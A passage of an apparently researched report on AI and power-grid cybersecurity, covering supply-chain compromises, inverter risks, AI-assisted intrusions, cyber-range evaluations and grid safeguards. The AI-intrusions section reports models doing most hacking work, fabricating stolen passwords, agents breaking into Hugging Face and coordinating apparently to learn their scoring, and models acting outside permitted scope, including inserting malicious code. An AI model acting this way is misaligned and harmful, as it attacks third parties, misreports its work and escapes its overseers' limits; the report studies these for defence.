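The attacker began testing stolen cloud keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' systems, and in a few cases then listed user accounts and permissions. The malware could also download more code later, but the file meant to direct it to that code was empty when researchers checked.

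LiteLLM first reported that the attacker had used one engineer's account to start the release, a second engineer's to approve it and a third's to delete the records. It later called parts of that report inaccurate or incomplete. If the attacker did use these accounts, a rule requiring a second person to approve each release offered no protection, because the attacker could act as both people.

There is no public evidence that either attack reached a grid control system. A more likely target would be a utility's cloud account, which might hold customer data, network models or the forecasting service.

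### One supplier, many utilities

The October attack resembles a 2020 case in which attackers broke into the build system of SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The US government identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Their program replaced one source file while the build system was assembling Orion, so engineers who reviewed the stored source code saw nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered software and sent it out as a normal update.

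Up to 18,000 customers installed the compromised SolarWinds update. NERC said in 2021 that about a quarter of the roughly 1,500 utilities that share information with it had done so. The attackers broke further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, well under 1% of those who had the update. So most of the utilities that installed it were exposed but not broken into further, because the attackers chose other targets.

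A shared supplier can also fail without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update that made its program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. It caused no known blackout, and grids can run for a while without many of their office computers. A similar fault in software that several control rooms share would be more serious.

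Concentration also matters when the product merely gives wrong answers. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each serve 5 GW, and each forecast is typically off by 3%, or 150 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 470 MW (150 × √10). If all ten use the same product and an update lowers every forecast by 3%, the total is 1,500 MW too low. A utility might have covered a shortfall with power from a neighbour, but in this case all the neighbours are short too.

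Cloud services create the same dependence. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automation disrupted services at many companies for hours. Two forecasting vendors are poor backups for each other if both run in the same Amazon data centres.

### Solar inverters and hidden radios

Solar and battery inverters usually contain little or no AI. They belong here because their makers can often update them over the internet, and because some grid software relies on the data they send.

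In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take apart imported equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and reach an inverter. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who didn't name the manufacturers, and could not determine how many devices were affected. The report contained no technical evidence that outsiders could check. DOE did not publicly confirm the finding. It said that it was hard to get manufacturers to disclose what their products can do, and that undocumented functions may have no malicious purpose. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it saw as a smear on China's achievements.

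There is better evidence that manufacturers can control inverters remotely. In November 2024, someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, according to the same Reuters report. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. If an inverter's normal internet connection already allows this kind of shutdown, it can be done without a hidden radio.

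Continental Europe's 3 GW of fast reserve equals the output of 600,000 home solar systems producing 5 kW each. An attacker who compromised a single update server controlling that many systems could use up the whole reserve by shutting them off at noon on a sunny day.

In April 2026, the European Commission reportedly barred EU money from projects that use inverters from "high risk" countries. PV Tech's *EU bans funding for energy projects using Chinese inverters* (2026) lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China is a major supplier. According to Finance.ua's *ЄС забороняє китайські сонячні інвертори через кіберзагрози*, an EU official told reporters that the decision was based on classified and public evidence from several member states, and that hostile countries could cause blackouts in the worst case. RTVI's *ЕС считает, что Китай может отключить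 свет в Западной Европе* reports that suppliers already in EU-funded projects could ask for an exemption, with decisions due by 1 November. China threatened countermeasures.

By autumn, the European Commission had refused to delay the phase-out of Chinese inverters, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). But *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) describes a draft that would judge suppliers individually instead of by country.

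Outsiders can't fully assess the Commission's case while part of the evidence is secret. Some of its supporters also have a commercial interest, such as the European Solar Manufacturing Council, which welcomed the funding ban and represents companies that compete with Chinese ones. Still, the argument for caution doesn't require proof of sabotage, because a government could order a manufacturer to use its existing access. Buying European equipment reduces that risk but protects less against hackers. Of the 46 security flaws that Xia mentions, most were in products from two Chinese manufacturers, but a few were in products from a German one.

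### Meters, chips and foreign models

Stewart and colleagues describe three ways for a utility to adopt AI: build it, buy a product that contains it, or install devices that contain it, such as smart meters. The utility has the least control over AI in devices. It may not know which model a meter runs, and it can't easily inspect thousands of meters on customers' walls.

Many smart meters also contain a switch that can disconnect the customer remotely. If a malicious update opened the switches in 500,000 homes that were each using 2 kW, the grid would lose 1 GW of demand at once. This case is hypothetical, and the attacker would have to get past the checks on both updates and commands. In 2025, a real attack disrupted the computer systems of Nova Scotia Power in Canada but didn't interrupt the electricity supply. The utility's meters kept measuring but couldn't send in their readings, so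 the company had to estimate bills.

Stewart and colleagues also list dependence on foreign models, chips and firmware as a risk. The risk from a foreign model depends largely on how the utility uses it. A foreign company that runs a model in its own cloud can change it overnight or end the service. The company can't do either if the utility has downloaded the model and runs it on a server without an internet connection, but the file may still contain a backdoor or malicious code.

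A utility can't avoid dependence on chips in this way, because very few companies make the ones that run large models. Domestic brands aren't automatically safe either. In July 2025, the security company Wiz described a flaw in software that the American company Nvidia makes to keep programs separate on shared AI servers. A malicious program could use the flaw to take over the whole server, including other customers' data. Wiz found the flaw through research and did not report any attack that used it.

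### What each defence would have caught

A component inventory lists all the libraries in a product, including those that other libraries depend on. It wouldn't have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, but a utility with an inventory could have searched it for the bad version within minutes. In the SolarWinds attack, the inventory would have shown a genuine version of Orion and raised no suspicion until someone else discovered the attack. An undocumented radio isn't on the manufacturer's list, so someone has to open the device and compare its parts with the list.

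Developers can digitally sign software files, as sensors can sign their readings. In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded their versions directly. Signatures could have exposed this if the project had signed its releases and users had checked the signatures. In October, however, the signature was valid because LiteLLM's own system had made it, as SolarWinds' system had in 2020. An AI model can likewise have a valid signature and still be compromised.

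A more detailed check might have worked in October. The Docker image's build record listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". Software that compared the two names exactly would have rejected the image, though a person could easily overlook the hyphen.

Lock files make a computer install the exact software versions that engineers have chosen and check each file's digital fingerprint. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs in March took the newest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image used fixed versions and was not affected. PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, which each lasted less than three hours, but not the SolarWinds attack, which stayed hidden for about nine months.

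Waiting to install updates also delays repairs to flaws. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published repair as a guide to attacking anyone who hasn't installed it yet. The company first suspected that the attacker in October had entered through a recently repaired flaw. PyPI therefore advises developers to combine the wait with a system that finds urgent security repairs and lets them through.

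Safe file formats would have blocked the malicious models on Hugging Face. Safetensors, one such format, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no code to run. It does not protect against bad numbers or a malicious library. A vendor that converts an old pickle file has to load it first, and should do so on an isolated computer.

Isolated testing means running an update on a copy of the system that is not connected to the real one. CrowdStrike's faulty update and the malware in March would both have crashed the copy immediately. In October, the test network could have recorded an unexplained attempt to send data to an outside address. The SolarWinds malware waited up to two weeks before doing anything suspicious, so a test of a few days would have missed it.

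Staged updates go to a few computers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Many customers had chosen to run an older version of its program, but that setting didn't cover this type of update. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control. A grid operator with a main and a backup control centre can do something similar by updating them on different days.

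A utility can secure that control in advance through contract terms that let it delay updates, oblige the vendor to report a break-in within hours, and keep remote access closed until the utility opens it. The right to delay updates would have helped CrowdStrike's customers. A contract can't physically prevent a manufacturer from switching off inverters remotely, so the utility also has to block the connection. Stewart and colleagues add that vendors may close or change owners long before the equipment wears out, so a contract should settle who will then maintain the software.

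Small utilities have the least bargaining power to demand any of this, and they can seldom test several products before choosing one, as large utilities can. They have adopted cloud services faster than large utilities, partly because regulators watch them less closely. INL's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) points to purchasing guidance that sets security requirements for the equipment's whole life, and to a federal project that helps utilities apply such methods directly. Small utilities can also buy together, as rural cooperatives can with Dairyland's AI platform. A group can negotiate terms that no member could get alone, but if all its members choose the same product, one bad update can reach them all.

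## What does AI add to attacks on the grid?

Attackers can also use AI against a utility that has no AI. Hackers caused blackouts before AI tools existed, so the question is how much easier AI makes an attack. In real cases from 2025 and 2026, AI models wrote code, searched networks and pointed an intruder towards industrial equipment. None of the AI-assisted attacks described here caused a power cut.

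### What attackers managed without AI

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) conclude in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* that the attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for six months or more. They opened breakers from the companies' control screens, wiped computers and ruined devices that carry commands to substations. Crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand, and some customers waited up to six hours for power.

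A year later, a purpose-built program opened breakers at a high-voltage substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Slowik (2019), in *CRASHOVERRIDE*, argues that the attackers wanted to do lasting damage. They also designed the program to disable protective relays, which would have left equipment unprotected while staff restored power, but coding errors made this part fail. In 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over both attacks.

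Language models couldn't write working programs of this kind at the time. Attackers have also become faster without AI. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the same Russian group caused another outage in Ukraine. The security company Mandiant estimated in 2023 that the group may have prepared the OT part of that attack in as little as two months.

Capable AI models were widely available by the time attackers struck Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles such incidents, describes coordinated sabotage during a spell of cold and snow. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, the attackers ruined the equipment that links the farms to the distribution companies' control rooms. The companies could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attackers had enough access to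 interrupt production, although the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

They also attacked a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software stopped their data-destroying program. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that they reached a smaller plant by entering through a wind farm and crossing a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with its equipment. There they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The plant's staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, but they restarted both quickly enough that the 50,000 residents it serves kept their heat and electricity.

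CERT Polska reports only one sign of AI, in an attack on a manufacturer by the same attackers that day. One function of the program that destroyed the company's files contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, so a language model probably wrote it. The function seems intended to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it was much slower than overwriting the whole file.

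Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure behind the attack matched that of a group called Berserk Bear. The security company Dragos blamed a different Russian group, with medium confidence, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026). Dragos also thought the attack looked opportunistic and rushed. If the attackers were short of time, faster tools could have helped them do more.

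We can learn little about AI from some recent attacks because nobody has published how they worked. In July 2026, for example, suspected Iranian hackers took a small British generator offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026).

### Where AI could help an attacker

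The Ukrainian and Polish attacks went through broadly the same stages. AI doesn't help equally with all of them:

| Stage | In Ukraine and Poland | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Malicious emails in 2015, poorly protected remote access in 2025 | Less skill and much less labour per target |
| Moving from IT to OT | Months in Ukraine in 2015, about a week of exploration at the smaller Polish plant | Less time, at least on weakly defended networks |
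| Understanding the physical process | Attackers watched control screens and stole technical documents | Less time to read documents, but little help with facts nobody wrote down |
| Causing an effect | Attackers opened breakers and stopped a turbine | Less skill to write scripts for common equipment |
| Hindering recovery | Attackers wiped computers and ruined field devices | Little, because destructive code was already cheap |

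The evidence that AI helps attackers is strongest for gaining entry and moving through office networks, where there are both real cases and controlled tests, and weakest for causing physical effects.

### AI in real intrusions

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking was espionage and didn't target a grid. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes a group called GTG-1002 that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Claude sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have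 obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Other security researchers doubted this account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes some who didn't believe that attackers could get so much more out of a model than ordinary users do. Critics also said Anthropic hadn't published technical traces that other companies could use to verify the story or look for the same intruders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look capable. The 90% figure also measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. If people choose the targets and build the system that directs the model, they might do a tenth of the work and still supply most of the skill.

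A case at a water utility is more relevant to the grid, because water and electricity companies use similar control equipment. In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the intruder showed no prior interest in industrial equipment. But while searching the network, Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the utility's operational technology (OT), rated it an important target and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the OT network.

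Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for the intruder, with 49 modules based on publicly known techniques. Dragos thinks that AI cut days or weeks of programming to hours. It concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems easier for intruders to notice. Dragos sells products that monitor OT networks, so it benefits from telling utilities that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough. In Monterrey, as far as Dragos could tell, a password kept the intruder out of the OT network.

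By August 2026, attackers were also using AI to target the controllers themselves. Five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that they were aiming AI-generated scripts at Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. These small industrial computers run equipment such as pumps and turbines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists energy and water among the sectors at risk. The agencies believe that AI greatly reduces the time, effort and expertise needed to write working scripts, according to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. However, the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

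The warning is still important because the attackers in Poland stopped the turbine through controllers from the same Siemens series. Those attackers knew how to use the controllers, but a less skilled attacker might now get some of that knowledge from a language model.

#### More targets for the same effort

Small utilities are at greater risk when attacks take less expert time, because many of them weren't worth an expert's time before. Suppose a team of ten experts needs two weeks of one person's work for each target. It can try about 260 targets a year. If AI lets each expert supervise ten attempts at once, the team can try 2,600, which is close to the number of electric utilities in the United States.

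Some of these utilities have very little protection. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, McDonnell (2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, describing small municipal utilities "where you have one person working on IT". Some of these small utilities supply military bases. Fitzsimmons said that the United States had avoided a large-scale grid breach up to March 2026, but that hackers had probably already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were waiting for a useful moment. Saving a few weeks of work makes little difference to intruders who are willing to wait for years.

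Statistics on AI-assisted attacks are much less informative than these cases. The trade magazine POWER repeats a claim by CrowdStrike, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, that attacks by "adversaries using AI" rose by 89% in a year. The percentage doesn't show how many attacks there were or what the AI did in them. A group that uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in its emails might count as much as one that automates a whole intrusion. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, reports that the fastest AI-assisted attacks take 25 minutes from entry to stealing data, but attackers need longer to take control of a power plant.

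### What tests on simulated networks show

Controlled tests give a better idea of how far a model can get without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. The model has to steal data from a protected database in a 32-step attack, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

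In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part, so the test did not show whether it could handle the industrial equipment.

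A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. These rates are uncertain because there were so few attempts, and three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the Cooling Tower successes show that a model can carry out every step of an attack on that simulated industrial system.

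AI makes such an attack only somewhat cheaper. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost up to $1,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. With a 60% success rate, an attacker would pay up to about $1,700 per success, compared with $3,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. A bigger advantage is that anyone with access to a model can run a hundred copies of it at once, while experts are scarce.

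#### Why a real network is harder

In AISI's tests, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. The designers also built in a series of weaknesses that leads to the goal, which a real network may not have. The tests have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore doesn't claim that the models could attack well-defended systems.

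Defenders could lower an attacker's chance of success by detecting failed attempts. Suppose an AI model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. If nobody is watching, an attacker can keep running it until it succeeds. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of eventual success is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If nine in ten failures lead to a shutout, it falls to about 32%. Detecting failures can't bring it below 30%, because that is the chance that the first attempt succeeds.

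Models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks they can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, where length is the time a task takes human experts. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. The estimates for the newest models are rough, because only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. Stronger models have come out since.

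Companies can monitor their own models and block people who misuse them. They can't do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the smaller gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's recent jump.

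Some AI agents have attacked real organisations during tests, although no human had chosen those targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model repository. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI counted 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and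 switched off the filters against misuse. Utilities usually plan for attackers who have a reason to target them, but an agent that strays from its task might attack a poorly protected utility for no reason the utility would recognise.

### From a security flaw to a blackout

AI's most impressive results are in finding software flaws. According to POWER, the AI model Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used for firewalls. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary user account. POWER suggests that the same kind of attack could compromise a utility's SCADA system.

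AI could help an attacker, but full control of a computer is only part of what an attack requires. The attacker has to reach that computer, get from there to equipment that matters, and know what to do with it. Then the grid's reserve and other barriers have to fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 20% chance of entering a given utility, a 30% chance of getting from there to OT, a 10% chance of understanding the process well enough and a 50% chance of then causing an outage. The overall chance of an outage is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.3%. If AI raises the first two chances to 80% and 60%, the overall chance rises eightfold to 2.4%. Even if AI made the first two stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 5% unless the later stages also became easier.

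An attacker who tries 1,000 utilities would still succeed 24 times instead of about three. Most successes would be small local outages. To black out a region, attackers would have to disconnect a lot of generation or several important lines within a short time. In Poland, even disconnecting 30 farms at once would not have been enough.

#### Why knowledge of the site matters

Every utility has its own equipment, names and wiring, and an attacker can't learn these from the public web. In Poland, the attackers couldn't connect to some motor drives at the smaller plant because they had the wrong technical details. CERT Polska attributes this to incomplete reconnaissance. The 2016 attackers used a program designed to disable the relays, but it failed. Rehearsing an attack on a live plant without being noticed is also hard, and a replica is expensive.

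But attackers can get around this obstacle. In Ukraine in 2015, the power companies' own control screens showed them what each switch did. In Poland, they searched stolen accounts for emails and files about SCADA systems and changes to the OT network. A language model can read thousands of pages of technical documents in minutes, a task that used to take specialists weeks. It can't recover what nobody wrote down, such as a cable that an engineer rerouted years ago, and it may state a wrong guess as confidently as a fact.

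How much knowledge an attacker needs also depends on the goal. The attackers stopped the Polish turbine by switching its controllers off and locking them with a password, without needing to understand how the turbine worked. Damaging the turbine, or timing its loss to start a cascade of failures, would have taken much more knowledge. AI is therefore likely to make crude disruption easier before it makes a regional blackout easier.

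#### Physical attacks

Attackers can damage the grid without computers. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. AI could in principle help someone choose a target or guide a drone, but the best-known example of its use in planning a physical attack didn't involve the grid. Las Vegas police said that a man who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. This doesn't show that the answers made the attack possible or more harmful.

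### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and can give them source code, network diagrams and test systems that an attacker would have to steal.

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt to use this advantage. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 with a coalition of major technology companies, which use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers discover them. POWER advises utilities to follow the project's published recommendations and apply for access if they maintain open-source software for energy systems. Utilities also benefit indirectly because they run the same operating systems as everyone else. But many of their control systems contain specialised or very old code that a project focused on widely used software may never examine.

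OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that it would use its Daybreak programme to expand access to its models and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards. With these safeguards, a model might agree to look for weaknesses in a utility's own systems instead of refusing the request as dangerous. Staff would still have to judge the results and make the repairs, and a municipal utility with one IT employee may not have the time.

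#### Repairs that take months

Finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until the flaw is fixed. An office computer can update itself overnight, but utilities often can't repair OT without a planned outage, help from the vendor and approval from a regulator. POWER puts the delay at months or years.

Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published patch into a working attack, and AI cuts this to one day. An office computer patched after 14 days used to be safe from the attack but is now exposed for 13 days. A substation controller patched after 270 days was already exposed for 240 days and is now exposed for 269. Faster attacks therefore matter much more for office computers than for operational technology (OT) such as the controller, which was already exposed most of the time.

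For OT, the growing number of flaws is a bigger problem. The average number of unrepaired flaws equals the rate at which people find them multiplied by the average repair time. If researchers find two flaws a month in a utility's equipment and repairs take nine months, about 18 are open at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a month, about 90 are open, and the utility would have to cut the repair time to about eight weeks to get back to 18. If researchers publish the flaws and utilities can't keep up, a project like Glasswing could leave OT more exposed for a while, even as it makes office networks safer. AI can also write repairs, and POWER reports that an initially sceptical Linux developer found some of them good. This shortens the wait for the vendor, but utilities still have to wait for the next planned outage to install the repairs.

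Many attackers don't need new flaws. In Poland, the attackers made much of their progress using factory-default passwords. Some of the devices they ruined could have checked whether new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had turned that check on. AI may be good at finding mistakes like these. Over two weeks, AISI had several models search a test version of its own research platform for insecure settings. The models found real problems, which AISI staff then fixed. A utility should be more careful with such a search, because some old controllers crash when they receive unexpected messages.

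#### Detecting intruders

An intrusion detector can learn normal activity and raise an alarm when something differs. This should be easier on an OT network than on an office network, because industrial devices tend to exchange the same kinds of messages with the same other devices every day. But intrusions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, as with the classifier of insecure grid states.

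At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers got in through a controller that communicated with the distribution company. On 21 December, eight days before the attack, they used it to search the plant's internal network. A detector that flagged the search would have given the staff more than a week to respond. A learned model could probably have caught it, but so could a fixed list of permitted connections, which CERT Polska recommends.

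The defence that worked at the large plant was also simple. Ordinary antivirus software had not recognised the destructive program, which had already started on more than 100 machines. Other security software stopped it after detecting changes to decoy files, which no legitimate program needed to change. The attackers tried a slightly different version that day, and the same software blocked it.

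AI may be more useful for reading the records that such systems produce. Palo Alto Networks claims that in 75% of breaches, the records contained signs of the intruder that nobody acted on in time. Amazon Web Services claims that AI has cut the time its engineers spend analysing these records from six hours to seven minutes. Both companies sell security products, and faster analysis is better only if it misses no more than the slower analysis did. DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a publicly funded programme in which national laboratories and utilities are developing tools to detect intruders in energy systems, advise staff during an incident and keep equipment running while an attacker is still inside.

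#### Limiting the effect of an attack

If an attacker disconnects generators or lines, AI might help keep the rest of the grid running by making load shedding more selective. Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to choose where and how much load to disconnect so that the voltage recovers after a fault. Such a program could cut off fewer customers than a fixed rule and respond to situations the rule's designers hadn't considered, such as the rising voltage in the Iberian blackout.

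Huang and colleagues tested their program in simulation, which may not include the conditions it would face during a cyberattack. The attackers in Poland cut the links between wind farms and control rooms, so a program that relied on measurements from those farms would have had to act without them. False measurements could also mislead the program, as they could any learned controller. The simple relays it would replace use only the frequency or voltage at their own location, so they are less flexible but much harder to deceive from a distance.

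## Which safeguards limit the damage whatever the cause?

An attacker who falsifies a reading and a technician who forgets to update a record can lead a model to the same bad advice. Grid operators therefore need safeguards that work even when nobody knows why an output is wrong. Many of these test how the output would affect the grid rather than how the model produced it.

### One recommendation from start to finish

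Suppose two power plants supply a city's 1,500 MW of demand. A plant in the west produces 900 MW at $20 per MWh, and a plant in the city produces the other 600 MW at $50. Three identical lines, each rated at 1,000 MW, connect the western plant to the city, but one has been out for maintenance since the morning. An AI system recommends how to divide the work between the plants, and its advice goes through these steps (all numbers are invented):

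1. Software checks the inputs. The two working lines carry 450 MW each, which matches the western plant's 900 MW, so the readings are plausible.
2. A second test compares the state of the grid with the training data. One line was out in 2% of the training examples. The test flags only conditions found in less than 1%, so it raises no warning.
3. The model recommends moving 200 MW from the city plant to the western one. This would save 200 × (50 − 20) = $6,000 an hour, so it passes the cost test.
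4. Conventional software calculates the flows. Each line would carry 550 MW, well below its rating. But if either line failed, the other would have to carry 1,100 MW, which is 100 MW too much. The software rejects the recommendation and offers the largest safe change, 100 MW, which saves $3,000 an hour.
5. A fixed limit allows no change above 150 MW and none faster than 10 MW a minute. The reduced change passes if it takes ten minutes.
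6. The control-room operator sees the change, the saving and the line that limits it, and approves.
7. The plants adjust their output. Software compares the flow on each line with the expected 500 MW and stops the change if the difference exceeds 20 MW.
8. If the AI system stops responding or the flows look wrong, conventional dispatch software takes over.

The original recommendation would have been safe the day before, when all three lines were in service and the loss of one would have left 550 MW on each of the others.

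### Checking the inputs

A plausibility check catches stuck sensors, impossible values and readings that contradict their neighbours. Designing one takes some knowledge of the equipment. For example, Stewart and colleagues point out that a zero in SCADA data may mean that a sensor is offline. The check misses false readings that agree with each other, and if its limits are too strict, it rejects real readings taken during record cold.

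A test for unfamiliar conditions has to look at combinations of inputs, because each value can be normal on its own. Suppose demand at −10 °C has averaged 65 GW, with a standard deviation of 3 GW. A demand of 45 GW is common in spring, but at −10 °C it is more than six standard deviations too low. For many inputs at once, engineers can use the Mahalanobis distance *d*, given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

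where x is the list of current inputs, μ is their average in the training data and Σ describes how they vary together. A large *d* means that the model has seen little like the present situation.

Line outages are a good reason to run such a test. Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, found that models which performed well on an intact grid lost a lot of accuracy after one line was disconnected. But the test can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the model's inputs. For example, it would have missed the 2020 lockdowns if the model used only the weather and the calendar. The test also tends to make the AI unavailable in unusual conditions, when staff may most want help.

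### Checking the effect on the grid

A power-flow check can stop a bad command whether it came from a hidden instruction, a training error or a typing mistake. In Rafy's simulation, the check rejected 461 commands. Half of them would have opened a line, and the rest would have changed a plant's output or disconnected customers. The software reported which limit each command would have broken, which is more useful to an operator than a refusal with no explanation.

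The check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds, but it was tested on a network of only 14 nodes and did not calculate voltages. It accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands when actual demand differed from the readings by up to 20%, compared with 30% when the line ratings were overstated. This difference is plausible because random errors in demand partly cancel, while the rating errors all made lines seem able to carry more power than they safely could.

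#### When the check and the model share an error

In the example, the network records might wrongly show three lines in service. The check would then predict only 550 MW on each remaining line after a failure, and approve the original recommendation. The present flows would reveal the mistake, because each line would carry 300 MW if the records were right, and the meters show 450 MW.

Xia simulated wrong switch records of this kind on a local network. The standard tests for bad data prevented every unsafe approval, but they also made the check reject every safe request until someone corrected the records. Smaller errors were harder to catch. When the records placed a solar plant on the wrong one of a line's three wires, the check approved 42% of unsafe requests. Comparing the result with independent meters reduced this to 28%.

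Adding a trial step reduced it further, to 12%. The software carries out a quarter or half of the change, then compares the grid's response with the prediction. In the two-plant example, moving 40 MW should add 20 MW to each line if two are in service, but only about 13 MW if three are. A trial step takes time, and it has to be safe even if the prediction is wrong.

A wider safety margin is simpler but can block many safe requests. With a margin of 0.5% of normal voltage, Xia's check rejected 51% of safe requests when there was no attack, yet approved 71% of unsafe ones under attack. A 1% margin rejected all the safe requests and still let through 22% of the unsafe ones. All the requests in this test were close to the limit, so a margin would reject a smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation.

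A neural network that approximates power flow calculations can quickly screen thousands of options, as long as a conventional solver checks the one that staff intend to use. The network itself is a poor final check. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) showed on a 14-node grid that engineers can systematically find inputs that make an advanced model of this type fail.

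#### Making an assistant use the check

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant in which the language model only chooses software tools and explains their results. Conventional software does the calculations and sends the numbers straight to the operator's screen, so the language model can't misquote them. A person must approve any action that would change something.

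Making such a check compulsory protects against an agent that would skip it, but doesn't make up for flaws in the check. In Xia's tests, two Claude models that were free to ignore the check used it in at least 93% of cases. Making it compulsory didn't reduce the number of unsafe actions, because nearly all of those that remained had passed the check. A simple program that never chose to use the check caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory, though none of the program's safe requests got through either.

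### Limits built into a model or placed around it

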